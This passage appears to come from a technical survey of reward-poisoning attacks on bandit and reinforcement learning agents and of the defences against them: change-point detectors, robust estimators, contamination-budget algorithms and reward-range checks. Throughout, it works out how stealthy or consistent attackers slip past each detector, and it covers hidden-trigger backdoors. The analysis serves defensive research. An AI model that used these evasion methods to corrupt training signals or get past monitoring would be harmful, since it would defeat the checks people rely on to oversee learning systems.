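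If the rewards are false from the first try, there is no change to find. CUSUM would still catch the attack if μ₀ were set to the true 0.8, but a defender who estimated μ₀ from the training run would get 0.2, and the score would stay near zero.

A learning agent's average reward should rise as it learns, so a change in the average may be a sign of success. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in a team of agents, one agent's new policy can also change the rewards the others get. For a single agent, monitoring each state-action pair separately avoids much of this difficulty. *DARLING* (2026) does this with a change detector on each pair's reward history, and others on the transitions. But an efficient agent soon stops trying actions that look poor, so it might never observe a change in their rewards. *DARLING* therefore has the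 agent probe its options at regular intervals.

The other problem is what to do after an alarm. *DARLING* restarts learning, which makes sense in the naturally changing environments it was designed for, where old experience goes out of date. But if the change is the start of an attack, the old rewards are the genuine ones, and restarting discards them and trains the agent on false rewards alone. Those rewards are consistent from then on, so the detectors find no further change. Wang and colleagues leave the response to an alarm open but mention restarting the reward estimates as one option, which would carry the same risk. A safer response to an unexplained change would be to keep the earlier data and investigate.

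### The homogeneity test

Wang and colleagues designed their detector for a defender who doesn't know any arm's normal average. They adapted the idea from a 1982 paper on rainfall records, which asks whether a long series of measurements is all of one kind. After every pull of an arm, the learner computes the running average of all the rewards it has received from that arm and draws an interval around it. The interval after n pulls extends a distance β on either side of the average:

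$$\beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L_n}{n}}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad L_n = \ln\frac{N(\pi n)^2}{3\delta}$$

Here N is the number of arms, σ describes how noisy the rewards are, and δ is the false alarm rate allowed over the whole run. Rewards between 0 and 1 always satisfy the test's noise assumption with σ = 0.5.

The alarm sounds when the intervals around an arm's successive running averages have no point in common. If the rewards are genuine, all the intervals probably contain the arm's true average, because the logarithm makes them wide enough. The chance that the interval after n pulls misses the true average is at most 6δ/(π²Nn²). Summing this bound over all n gives δ/N, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6, and summing over the N arms gives δ. The probability of any false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the run lasts.

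Take A and B again, with σ = 0.5, N = 2 and δ = 0.05. Suppose A gives its true average of 0.8 over the first 1,000 pulls. β is then about 0.10, so the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90. The attacker now starts inverting A's rewards, and the next 1,000 pulls average 0.2. The running average over all 2,000 pulls is 0.5 and β is about 0.07, so the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.57. This doesn't overlap with the earlier interval, so the learner can detect that something is wrong. It could have done so about 430 pulls after the attack began, when the intervals first stopped overlapping.

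If the attacker inverts A's rewards from the first pull, the running average stays close to 0.2. The intervals shrink but all still contain 0.2, so the only alarms are the rare false ones that a genuine arm might also cause.

The homogeneity test is slow compared with CUSUM, which caught the same change in about 16 pulls but was given A's normal average. The homogeneity test works without that figure, and a long genuine history dilutes the false rewards in the running average. Small changes can take extremely long to detect. If A's average fell from 0.8 to 0.7 after 1,000 pulls, the test would need over 1.5 million more to raise an alarm.

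The test also needs some genuine rewards from before the attack. With the same settings and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2, the interval becomes narrow enough to exclude 0.2 after about 15 genuine pulls. If the attack begins earlier than that, the later intervals can all fit inside the early ones. An attacker can therefore pass this test without falsifying rewards consistently throughout training.

### Which attacks the homogeneity test catches

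Wang and colleagues proved that the test works against many attacks on two common bandit algorithms: UCB1, a standard version of UCB, and ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average so far but occasionally picks one at random. An attack is effective if it makes the learner choose the target arm in nearly all rounds while the contamination budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The test will probably catch an effective attack if the first arm the learner pulls is truly much better than the target arm.

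The proof depends on the reward from that first pull. The interval around it extends a distance β(1), and the attacker avoids an alarm only if every later interval for the arm overlaps it. In the long run, therefore, the attacker cannot push the arm's running average more than β(1) below the first reward. If the first reward exceeds the target arm's true average by more than β(1), the first arm will continue to look better. The attacker could raise the target arm's rewards instead, but would have to do so on nearly every pull, which would require a budget proportional to the length of training.

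In the ten-arm simulations, σ was 0.1 and δ was 0.05, so β(1) was about 0.36. If the first reward were 1.0 and the target arm's true average were 0.5, an attacker with a slowly growing budget would therefore either set off the alarm or, with high probability, fail. If the first reward were 0.8, the difference would be only 0.3 and the guarantee would not apply.

The condition can be impossible to meet when rewards are noisier. With the settings of the A and B example, β(1) is 1.56. Rewards in that example lie between 0 and 1, so no first reward can exceed the target's average by that much. The test can still raise an alarm, as it did when the attack began halfway through, but this guarantee never applies to success-or-failure rewards such as clicks.

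Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and 30 arms over 20,000 rounds, repeating each experiment 20 times. At both sizes, the test detected the baseline, a well-known attack from 2018, with high probability, usually before the learner had chosen the target arm many times. The conditions favoured the test because the arms' true averages came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, ten times the noise in the rewards, so an attacker often had to make large changes.

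They also showed that some attacks still pass. If the attacker falsifies consistently, shifting every reward from an arm by the same amount, every running average for that arm shifts by that amount too. The differences between the averages are the same as without an attack, so the chance of an alarm is no higher than the false alarm rate, whatever the size of the shift. The stealthy attack of Wang and colleagues uses such constant shifts for most arms. When the first reward is low enough, it succeeds against UCB1 and ε-greedy with high probability, using a budget that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the simulations, it ran to the end without detection.

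The first-pull condition gives limited protection against a well-informed attacker because it depends on the first reward as the learner received it. Wang and colleagues assume nobody can control this reward, and their attacker uses it as a reference point for falsifying the other arms' rewards. An attacker who already knew the true averages would not need a reference point and could falsify the first reward as well.

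The protection also depends on the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues constructed a bandit algorithm that has low regret, yet a stealthy attack on it succeeds almost every time, whatever the first reward. They also proved that stealthy attacks must fail under some conditions against algorithms with little randomness in their choices, such as UCB1. A defender therefore can't assume that results about the test for UCB1 will hold for other algorithms.

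### Attackers who have to avoid suspicion

A detector that never raises an alarm can still be useful if it deters the attacker from some manipulations. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models this effect by restricting the attacker to a set of permitted manipulations, which excludes those that are physically impossible or would risk detection. For rewards, the set can depend on the current state, the action and the true reward.

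Planning the best attack on an agent with a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, in which the attacker chooses the actions. Such processes have an optimal policy that is a fixed rule, so an attacker who follows it always gives the same false reward for the same state, action and true reward. If the environment stays the same, this is consistent falsification. Limits on individual manipulations therefore don't force the attacker into the irregular behaviour that change-point tests detect.

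This result doesn't carry over directly to an agent that is still learning, because such an agent's behaviour depends on the rewards it has received. McMahan and colleagues extend their method to agents that act on a limited amount of past experience, which they include in the attacker's state. The attacker's best rule may then depend on what the agent has learned, which would make the attack adaptive and allow a detector to look for inconsistencies in the rewards. A defender may therefore be able to force the attacker to choose between a faster, adaptive attack and a consistent one that is harder to detect.

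McMahan and colleagues tested an agent on a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava, where the attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored corner regions. The agent's usual policy earned 3 without an attack, −100 under the best attack on its observations, and −160 under the best attack on its actions. The researchers then computed a policy for an agent that knew which regions were unmonitored. This agent took a route between them and earned 3 even under the strongest attack. None of these attacks falsified rewards, but the experiment illustrates how a defender can benefit from knowing where monitoring works. McMahan and colleagues conclude that their optimal defence may be of little use against an attacker who is too powerful, and that better detection is critical because it restricts what the attacker can do.

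The detector determines how far an attacker can falsify rewards. The homogeneity test limits how much an attacker can shift an arm's average reward after the first few pulls, but it doesn't limit a shift that was there from the start.

### Baselines from outside the attack

A detector can catch consistent falsification if its baseline comes from a period before the attack. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has learned its Q-values while nobody was interfering. Afterwards, on each visit to a state-action pair, the defender computes

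$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\hat V(s'),$$

where V̂(s′) is the highest learned Q-value in the next state. This compares what the agent expected with what it got, including the estimated value of where it ended up. With correct Q-values and no attack, the average of d for each pair tends to zero. If the learned Q-values are wrong by at most ε, the average can be as large as (1 + γ)ε without any attack, so Rani and Franceschetti set the alarm threshold there.

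In their model, the attacker feeds the agent false states, and the rewards change as a result. The algebra is simpler if the attacker changes only the rewards. Shifting a pair's reward by a fixed amount then shifts its average d by the same amount in the opposite direction. The alarm is certain in the long run if the shift is larger than 2(1 + γ)ε and the agent keeps visiting the pair. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.38. Keeping the false reward perfectly consistent doesn't help the attacker, because the defender compares it with Q-values from before the attack. If the attacker interferes only half the time, the average moves half as far, so the shift has to be twice as large to guarantee detection.

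Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on an agent moving along a line of eleven positions, with the highest reward in the middle. The attacker first eavesdropped to learn how the system behaved, then imitated it. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of agent and attacker training times, and the chance of detection rose as the agent trained for longer relative to the attacker. In line with their theory, the training time the agent needed for detection grew in proportion to the attacker's.

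The clean period is essential. If the attack begins at the start of learning, the Q-values fit the false rewards, and the average of d tends to zero for every pair, as it would without an attack.

Other recent detectors also depend on clean data. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) looks for agents that exploit flaws in their scoring rules, and adjusts its alarm thresholds to the early phase of training. An attacker active in that phase would influence the thresholds. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) evaluates a CUSUM screen for training data, with a threshold set to flag about 5% of clean trajectories. The screen compares each transition with a trusted reference model's prediction. An attacker who falsifies only rewards leaves the transitions unchanged, so this screen would not detect the falsification. A similar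 screen for rewards would require a trusted model of the rewards.

Security checks on the communication link have a related weakness. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that delays rewards so that the agent credits them to the wrong actions. Secure timestamps can reveal the delay, but the survey reports that an attacker can still slow learning substantially by shifting rewards in a way that stays consistent over time.

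The baseline can also come from training in other environments. *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes training an agent in several environments and comparing how much the rewards vary between them. The defender flags an attack if the variance is too large relative to what they would expect without one. Suppose the expected average rewards in three environments are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.01. If an attacker lowers the last one to 0.2, the variance rises to about 0.10, roughly ten times the expected value. Because the comparison is between environments, the false rewards stand out even if they have been the same since the first round.

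But if the attacker lowers all three averages by 0.6, the variance is 0.01 again and there is no alarm. Bouhaddi and Adi assume that the attacker can't poison every reward in every environment. The defender must also know what variance to expect, and the comparison is no longer useful if that estimate comes from rewards the attacker has already falsified.

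## Learning methods that tolerate some false rewards

A defender who can't find the false rewards may still limit the harm they do. Tolerant learning methods use estimates that a modest amount of false data can't change much, so they don't need an alarm or a period of clean data to calibrate it. But they rely on an assumption about how many rewards are false and how the attacker spreads them over the actions, which consistent falsification often violates.

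### Medians and trimmed means

A few false rewards can greatly distort an ordinary average. In the corridor of Zhang and colleagues, a move that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of −0.1. Suppose the agent makes one such move 100 times and an attacker replaces ten of the rewards with −50. The mean falls to −5.09, but the median, the middle value when the rewards are in order, is still −0.1. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of false values it can withstand. This is zero for the mean, because one sufficiently extreme value can move the mean anywhere, and one half for the median.

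The median is a poor substitute for the mean when rewards are noisy. An action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise has a mean reward of 0.8 but a median of 1. A common compromise is the trimmed mean, which ignores the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), Maity and Mitra proved that falsifying a small fraction of rewards can produce arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), they built a trimmed mean into the update rule. Their algorithm keeps every reward it has received for each state-action pair. It splits each pair's rewards into two halves, uses one half to choose upper and lower cut-offs, and averages the rewards in the other half that lie between those cut-offs. The update uses this average instead of the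 latest reward. As a second safeguard, the algorithm replaces the average with zero if it is implausibly large.

The analysis uses a model named after the statistician Peter Huber. Each reward is false with probability ε, which is less than one half, independently of everything else. The attacker can give the false rewards any values at all. If a pair has M rewards with standard deviation σ, the error of the trimmed mean is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

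$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{M}}\right).$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Maity and Mitra proved that no method can avoid an error of this kind. For example, suppose 1% of an action's rewards are 10 and the rest are 0. The true average is 0.1 if the 10s are genuine and 0 if an attacker added them. No amount of data can distinguish these two cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. If the 10s are genuine, the standard deviation is about 1, and √ε is 0.1, so the formula allows an error of about this size. In the Q-values, errors can build up over future steps to 1/(1 − γ) times as much, or ten times if γ is 0.9.

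Less noisy rewards are easier to protect. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) showed that if the defender knows the range of genuine rewards, the algorithm can clip all rewards to that range, and the error then grows with ε instead of √ε. If genuine rewards have no noise, the median recovers them exactly as long as they are in the majority.

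### Learning within a contamination budget

The bandit algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can falsify rewards in any pattern, but must choose the false rewards before the learner draws an arm and can't exceed the contamination budget C.

They start from a method called active arm elimination. The learner tries the arms in turn, draws a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and permanently drops an arm once its interval lies wholly below another's. An attacker who falsifies the first few rewards can therefore get the best arm dropped for good. If the learner knows C, it can prevent this by widening the intervals. After n pulls of an arm, alterations that add up to C can have moved its average by at most C/n, so the interval should extend a distance

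$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{C}{n}$$

on either side, where K is the number of arms, T the number of rounds and δ the accepted chance of failure. With two arms, 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and C = 50, this distance is 0.87 after 100 pulls and 0.17 after 1,000. The learner takes longer to drop anything, but it will probably never drop the best arm.

The learner rarely knows C, and a cautious guess slows learning even when nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run about log T copies of the elimination method. In each round, the learner picks copy ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. If C is 50, it picks the sixth copy in about one round in 64, so on average that copy receives less than one unit of the alteration and behaves almost as if there were no attack. The faster copies make most of the early decisions. When a slower copy drops an arm, all the faster ones must drop it too,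 and if a copy has no arms left, the learner uses a slower one instead.

The drawback is that C multiplies the ordinary regret. Up to logarithmic and constant factors, the regret can be as high as KC times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is the gap between an arm's average reward and the best arm's.

Gupta and colleagues reduced this with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. At the end of an epoch, it estimates every arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone. In the next, it pulls each arm about 1/Δ² times, up to a constant, so an arm that seems to be 0.1 behind gets 25 times as many pulls as one that seems to be 0.5 behind. An attacker can make the best arm look bad for one epoch, but the arm still gets a few pulls in the next, and those give a fresh estimate. Keeping it down for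 another epoch costs about four times as much, because the epoch is four times as long. BARBAR's regret is at most of order

$$KC + \sum_i \frac{\log^2(KT)}{\Delta_i}.$$

C is now added to the regret from learning instead of multiplying it. The factor K remained because an attacker could use the budget in one epoch to lengthen the next, which gave inferior arms extra pulls. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) presents BARBAT, an algorithm that fixes the length of each epoch in advance and gives any spare pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. This reduces the first term of the regret bound from KC to C.

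Suppose there are ten arms, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, and a budget of C = 100. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the part of the regret bound that depends on C is 90,000 for the method of Lykouris and colleagues, 1,000 for BARBAR and 100 for BARBAT.

No algorithm can avoid the last of these losses. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two arms whose true average rewards differ by 1. An attacker makes the arms look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess between them. In each of those rounds it loses 1 with probability one half, so its expected loss over the C rounds is C/2.

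### Corrupted episodes

In problems with more than one state, researchers usually study tolerance to false rewards in episodes, which are runs of a fixed number of steps from the same starting state. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treat each complete policy as an arm and apply BARBAR's schedule to the policies. The learner can use the same experience to estimate the value of many policies, so it doesn't have to run each one separately.

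When the attacker falsifies only rewards, their regret bound for T episodes is of order √T + C, ignoring factors that depend on the environment's size. An earlier method had a bound of order C√T + C², where C is the number of corrupted episodes. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 out of a million episodes, by a total of 1 in each. The newer bound is then about 2,000. The earlier one is two million, which isn't useful if each episode can lose at most 1, because the total loss can't exceed one million anyway.

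Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees the agent's actions before falsifying anything. Their bound for this case is of order √T + C², so with a million episodes it stops being useful once C approaches 1,000.

These results are mainly theoretical, because the number of policies is enormous. Even the five-state corridor with two actions has 2⁵⁰ policies, or about a quadrillion, if an episode lasts ten steps and the policy can differ from step to step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration method is computationally inefficient.

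### When one pair takes all the corruption

Most of these guarantees limit the corruption of the data as a whole. A consistent attacker can concentrate it on a single state-action pair.

Suppose an agent collects 100,000 rewards, 1,000 for each of 100 pairs, and each pair's true reward is fixed. An attacker can falsify 1,000 rewards, or 1% of the total. If the false rewards are scattered at random, each pair has about ten, and the median of each pair's rewards is exactly right. But if the attacker always reports 0.2 for a pair whose true reward is 0.8, all of that pair's rewards are false. Their median is 0.2, and so is their trimmed mean, however much the algorithm trims. The medians of the other 99 pairs are still correct, but that doesn't help if the falsified pair is the one that matters.

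The theorems of Maity and Mitra don't cover this attack because they assume that each reward has the same independent chance of being false, which rules out an attacker who targets one state-action pair. In the error bound for their 2025 algorithm, the corruption term is divided by the share of visits that go to the least-visited pair, so if that pair gets 1% of visits, the term is 100 times larger. The 2026 algorithm removes this factor by collecting rewards in batches and updating the Q-values only once per batch. Rarely visited pairs are therefore no more exposed than others when the false rewards are scattered at random. But an attacker who chooses which pair to target needs fewer false rewards to falsify a rarely visited pair completely.

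The guarantees based on a contamination budget still hold, because they cover any pattern of falsification, but the budget can grow too large for them to be useful. An attacker who inverts arm A's rewards throughout training changes them by 1 in every round. C counts these changes even when the learner doesn't pick A, so over 10,000 rounds C is 10,000, and a loss "of order C" could mean losing all the reward. Chen and colleagues count the largest error on any pair at every step, so their budget also grows in proportion to the length of training when the attacker commits in advance.

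This also explains why such guarantees are compatible with Rangi and colleagues' finding that a logarithmic amount of contamination is enough to defeat any efficient bandit algorithm. In their analysis, altering a reward counts as contamination only if the learner actually receives that reward, and few such alterations occur once the learner stops trying A.

A bound of order C gives little more protection against consistent falsification than ordinary UCB does. Suppose the attacker shifts the arms' averages by at most d. UCB learns to pick the arm that is best according to the false averages. At worst, the attacker has lowered the best arm by d and raised another by d, so the learner's choice is at most 2d worse than the best. Over T rounds it loses at most 2dT, plus the usual loss from learning. C is at least about dT, so this loss is also of order C. BARBAR has an advantage over UCB when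 the attack is temporary. If an attacker inverts A's rewards for 500 rounds and then stops, C stays at 500 however long training continues, so the attack's contribution to BARBAR's bound also stays fixed.

A consistent attack with a small total budget does little harm. If an attacker shifts one arm's reward by 0.001 for 10,000 rounds, the total budget C is 10. The shift can change the learner's choice only between arms whose average rewards are within 0.001 of each other, so the learner loses at most 10 in reward.

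*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers learning from a stored dataset in which an attacker has contaminated a fraction of the records. It assumes that the environment is "linear", meaning that d known features of each state-action pair determine its reward and transitions. In this setting, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) bounds the loss due to corruption by a term proportional to d times the average alteration per record, and proves that no algorithm can do substantially better.

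In the earlier example of 100 pairs, if the attacker alters every reward of one pair by 1, the average alteration is 0.01. If the pairs have nothing in common, each needs its own feature, so d is 100 and the bound is about 1, as large as the alteration. If five features describe all 100 pairs, the bound is about 0.05. The other pairs then provide evidence about the falsified one. A median over the falsified pair's own history leaves out that evidence.

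### Comparing reports from several sources

A median can still help if it is taken across different sources instead of repeated readings from one source. Suppose nine robots independently report the reward for the same pair, and honest reports lie between 0.78 and 0.82. If four robots falsely report 0.2, the median is the lowest honest report, which is at least 0.78. If a fifth robot also reports 0.2, the median falls to 0.2.

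Keeping the false reports consistent over time does not help the attacker, because the defender compares each report with the other robots' reports about the same pair. An attacker who has controlled one robot since the first day still has only one vote. The agent in the earlier example could not make this comparison, because all 1,000 of its readings came through one channel.

The reports have to be independent, though. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of nine separate sensors, the chance of compromising at least five is about 0.09%. If all nine robots relay the reading of one sensor, the chance of falsifying a majority of the reports is 10%, the same as with a single robot. Nine identical false reports may even make the defender more confident. Shared software, a shared network link or a common supplier could also let an attacker falsify many reports at once.

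These methods suit federated learning, in which many devices train a common model without pooling their raw data. A central server usually averages the devices' updates, but it can take a median or trimmed mean instead. In reinforcement learning, the protection this gives depends on how many devices have experience of a particular state-action pair. If only three of nine devices have visited a rare state, two compromised devices among those three are enough to control the median there. Honest devices may also disagree because they work in different surroundings. The median or trimmed mean then treats an honest minority like an attacker, and the server may learn the wrong reward for the unusual location.

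Cooperation also divides the work of exploration. Hu and Chen extended BARBAT to V agents that face the same bandit problem and share what they learn. Each agent's regret, including the part due to corruption, is 1/V of what it would be alone, and the agents need to exchange only about V log T messages. But if an attacker falsifies the same arm's rewards for every agent throughout training, C still grows with the number of rounds, and sharing doesn't correct the false average.

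### Certified limits on adaptive attackers

It is easy to calculate how far false reports can move a median. The calculation is harder for a learner that adjusts many parameters after each new data point, because an attacker can watch the parameters and use them to choose the next false point. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate an upper limit, called a certificate, on the damage from any such strategy.

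In their model, each data point is false with a fixed probability, and the attacker chooses its value from a permitted set. Let θ be the learner's current parameters, z the false point, θ′ the parameters after the next update, and ℓ(θ) the damage at θ. For any function λ of the parameters,

$$\text{average damage} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

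This holds because the distribution of the parameters eventually settles. From then on, λ(θ′) and λ(θ) have the same average, so they cancel out and leave only the average of ℓ, which can't exceed its maximum. The defender looks for the λ that gives the lowest limit and doesn't have to find the attacker's best strategy.

Bose and colleagues computed these limits for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers, and used them to choose the learners' settings. In one experiment, they chose the settings on pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9, then tested a classifier on telling 1 from 7, with between 1% and 5% of the training data poisoned. They tried three kinds of attack, including two that followed the classifier's parameters as it learned. All three did less damage than the computed limit. The method also works for a simple model of how people rate the helpfulness of a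 chatbot's answers. Badly chosen settings left that model much more vulnerable.

The certificate covers adaptive attackers, who can choose to be consistent, so it also covers consistent attacks in which false points arrive at random. It doesn't cover an attacker who replaces every example of one rare kind, even if those examples make up only 1% of the data, because the guarantee holds only if genuine examples of each kind still get through.

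### Training a learner against attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a tolerant algorithm instead of designing one by hand. Their learner is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It reads the record of past actions and rewards and outputs the next action, so it can learn a new task without changing its parameters. They trained it on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker, and the attackers improved along with it.

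The main test used bandits with five arms and 500 rounds. The arms' true averages lay between 0 and 1, and the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker added a fixed offset to each arm's reward in a random 40% of rounds. The researchers compared the transformer trained against attackers with the same transformer without that training, a version of UCB that uses trimmed means, and Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. The table gives the average regret, which would be about 167 for choosing arms at random.

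| Learner | Attacker trained against the model | Random offsets | No attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 24 | 45 | 13 |
| Same transformer without that training | 64 | 27 | 12 |
| UCB with trimmed means | 86 | 18 | 16 |
| Thompson sampling | 106 | 19 | 9 |

Trimmed means did badly even though fewer than half of the rewards were false. The breakdown point is the fraction of false rewards at which an estimate can go arbitrarily wrong, but smaller errors are possible below it. If an attacker pushes 40% of an arm's rewards far upwards, the median of all its rewards lands at the 83rd percentile of the genuine ones, which is about 0.29 too high with this much noise. The best two of five such arms are only about 0.17 apart on average, so the error is easily large enough to change their order.

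The trained model did worse than all the others against random offsets, so its tolerance depends on the kind of attack it was trained against. Against an adaptive attacker, who responds to the learner's choices, a model trained only on fixed offsets had a regret of 88, about the same as Thompson sampling. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37, but raised the regret without an attack from 14 to 21.

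The trained model's advantage was smaller in a grid world with two goals. Under attack, it collected an average reward of 241 per episode, compared with 237 for a standard policy-gradient method and 198 for Q-learning. It achieved this in its first episode on each new grid, while the other two methods had 100 episodes to learn.

Each arm's offset was fixed in these experiments, as in consistent falsification, but 60% of its rewards were still genuine. Sasnauskas and colleagues note that standard guarantees would apply only if the learner can identify the true averages despite the corruption. If the attacker shifted every reward, the model could rely only on what it had learned about normal tasks from clean environments and an oracle that supplied the correct actions. It might learn to discount rewards from an arm that appears to average 2, because no genuine arm does, but an arm shifted from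 0.8 to 0.2 would look normal.

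## How limits on rewards confine a consistent attacker

A defender who knows something about genuine rewards can use that knowledge to check for false ones. Rewards may have to stay within a fixed range, lie close to an expected value, or keep a known relation to one another. These checks catch careless attackers. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid detection by obeying it, but this restricts the false rewards the attacker can use. How well a check protects the agent depends on how much harm the permitted false rewards can do.

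### Fixed ranges

The simplest check is whether each reward falls within the range the task can produce. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the defender work out the lowest and highest possible rewards before training and stop to investigate if any reward falls outside these limits.

Limiting rewards to a fixed range gives almost no protection in a bandit problem. If an attacker inverts arm A's rewards of 0 and 1, they are still 0s and 1s. The attack by Rangi and colleagues, which needs only about log T of contamination over T rounds, also keeps every reward between 0 and 1. It is consistent because every arm except the target always appears to give a reward of 0. A defender who expects those arms to give occasional positive rewards would notice the unbroken zeros, but Rangi and colleagues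 showed that a smaller reduction, of about twice each arm's estimated lead over the target, also works.

An attack on UCB fails if its total alteration to the rewards grows more slowly than log T, where T is the number of rounds, because UCB never stops trying any arm. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCB tries every arm at least log(T/2) times once T is large enough, whatever rewards it receives. With two arms and a million rounds, that is at least 13 tries of each. Because each arm's average covers at least this many rewards, the alteration's effect on it shrinks towards zero as T grows, and UCB ends up favouring the right arm. The minimum alteration is still too small to reassure a defender, since log T is only about 14 for a million rounds.

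A range check can limit an attacker more when actions have long-term consequences. Rathbun and colleagues studied hidden-trigger attacks, which train an agent to behave normally until a particular cue appears and then to take an action of the attacker's choice. In their simplest example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The bad action gives no reward and ends the task. The good action gives no reward at first but leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, for a total discounted value of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 if γ is 0.9. The attacker can falsify only the reward for the initial choice. Without a range check, a false reward of 10 would make the bad action look better when γ is 0.9. If a range check confines rewards to between 0 and 1, the bad action can't appear to be worth more than 1, so the attack fails whenever γ is above one half.

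In a simulation of merging onto a highway, two earlier hidden-trigger attacks produced rewards far outside the normal range. When Rathbun and colleagues clipped the false rewards to that range, the attacks succeeded much less often. Research on hidden triggers has since moved to small or bounded reward changes, which range checks miss. Rathbun and colleagues present a new attack that keeps every reward within the normal range, and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that keeps reward changes as small as possible.

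The range check in the two-action example works because the attacker can't falsify the later rewards. Huang and Zhu studied an attacker who can falsify costs by any amount, but only in some states, and worked out when that attacker can impose a target policy everywhere. Their condition depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Roughly, in each state where the attacker can't falsify costs, the target action must give the agent better access to states where the attacker can offer it a false benefit. If all the actions in such a state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the attacker can't change the agent's choice there. A range check limits the size of the false benefit, so it also limits how far from the falsified states the attacker can influence a decision.

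### A target policy that bounded rewards can't teach

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, compared bounded and unbounded false rewards in tasks made up of short episodes. An attacker whose false rewards can take any value can impose any target policy on any efficient learner with contamination of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, there are some target policies the attacker cannot impose.

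Their example has two states and episodes of two steps. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other state. The true average rewards are:

| State | Stay | Switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.60 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent always to stay. The proof assumes that the attacker falsifies only the rewards for switching. An agent that starts in the first state and stays for both steps earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches and then stays in the second state, it earns the false reward for switching plus 0.6. The false reward can't be lower than 0, so this route earns at least 0.6 and always looks better than staying in the first state. Without the lower limit, the attacker could report −0.2 for switching and reduce the route's total to 0.4.

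The assumption about which rewards the attacker alters is meant to limit the total amount of alteration. A successful attacker who altered the rewards for the target actions would have to do so in nearly every episode, which Rangi and colleagues count as too much. Without the assumption, the attacker in the example could succeed by raising the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to slightly over 0.3 and reporting 0 for switching. Two steps of staying would then be worth more than 0.6, and every reward would be within the range. The contamination would be slightly over 0.1 per episode, or about 100,000 over a million episodes.

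That might stop an attacker who has to intercept every message and risks exposure each time. But an attacker who miscalibrates a sensor only has to act once, and the sensor then gives the same false reading for the rest of training. Total contamination is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for this kind of consistent attacker, and impossibility results that rely on it give less protection than they appear to.

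### Limits on the size of each change

Sometimes the defender can be confident that no reward is wrong by more than an amount e, perhaps because a cruder instrument confirms each reward to within that margin. Huang and Zhu showed how far a consistent attacker can move the Q-values under this limit.

Let D be the largest difference, over all state-action pairs, between the Q-values the agent learns from false costs and those it would learn from true ones. Falsification changes the immediate cost in each Q-value by at most e. It changes the discounted future cost by at most γD, because the values of the next states can't differ by more than D. Therefore

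$$D \le e + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

If γ is 0.9, the Q-values can move by at most ten times the largest falsification; if γ is 0.99, by a hundred times.

Huang and Zhu call this result "No Butterfly Effect" because a tiny falsification can't cause a huge change in what the agent learns. The result also means that the attacker can't succeed if the falsified costs stay within a certain region around the true costs. If installing the target policy requires moving some Q-value by at least m, the attacker has to falsify some cost by at least (1 − γ)m.

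Suppose the better of two actions has a Q-value 0.5 above the other's. The attacker can reverse their order with the least change by lowering the higher value by 0.25 and raising the lower one by 0.25, so m is 0.25. The bound then guarantees safety only if every falsification changes the reward by less than 0.025 at a discount factor of 0.9, or by less than 0.0025 at 0.99.

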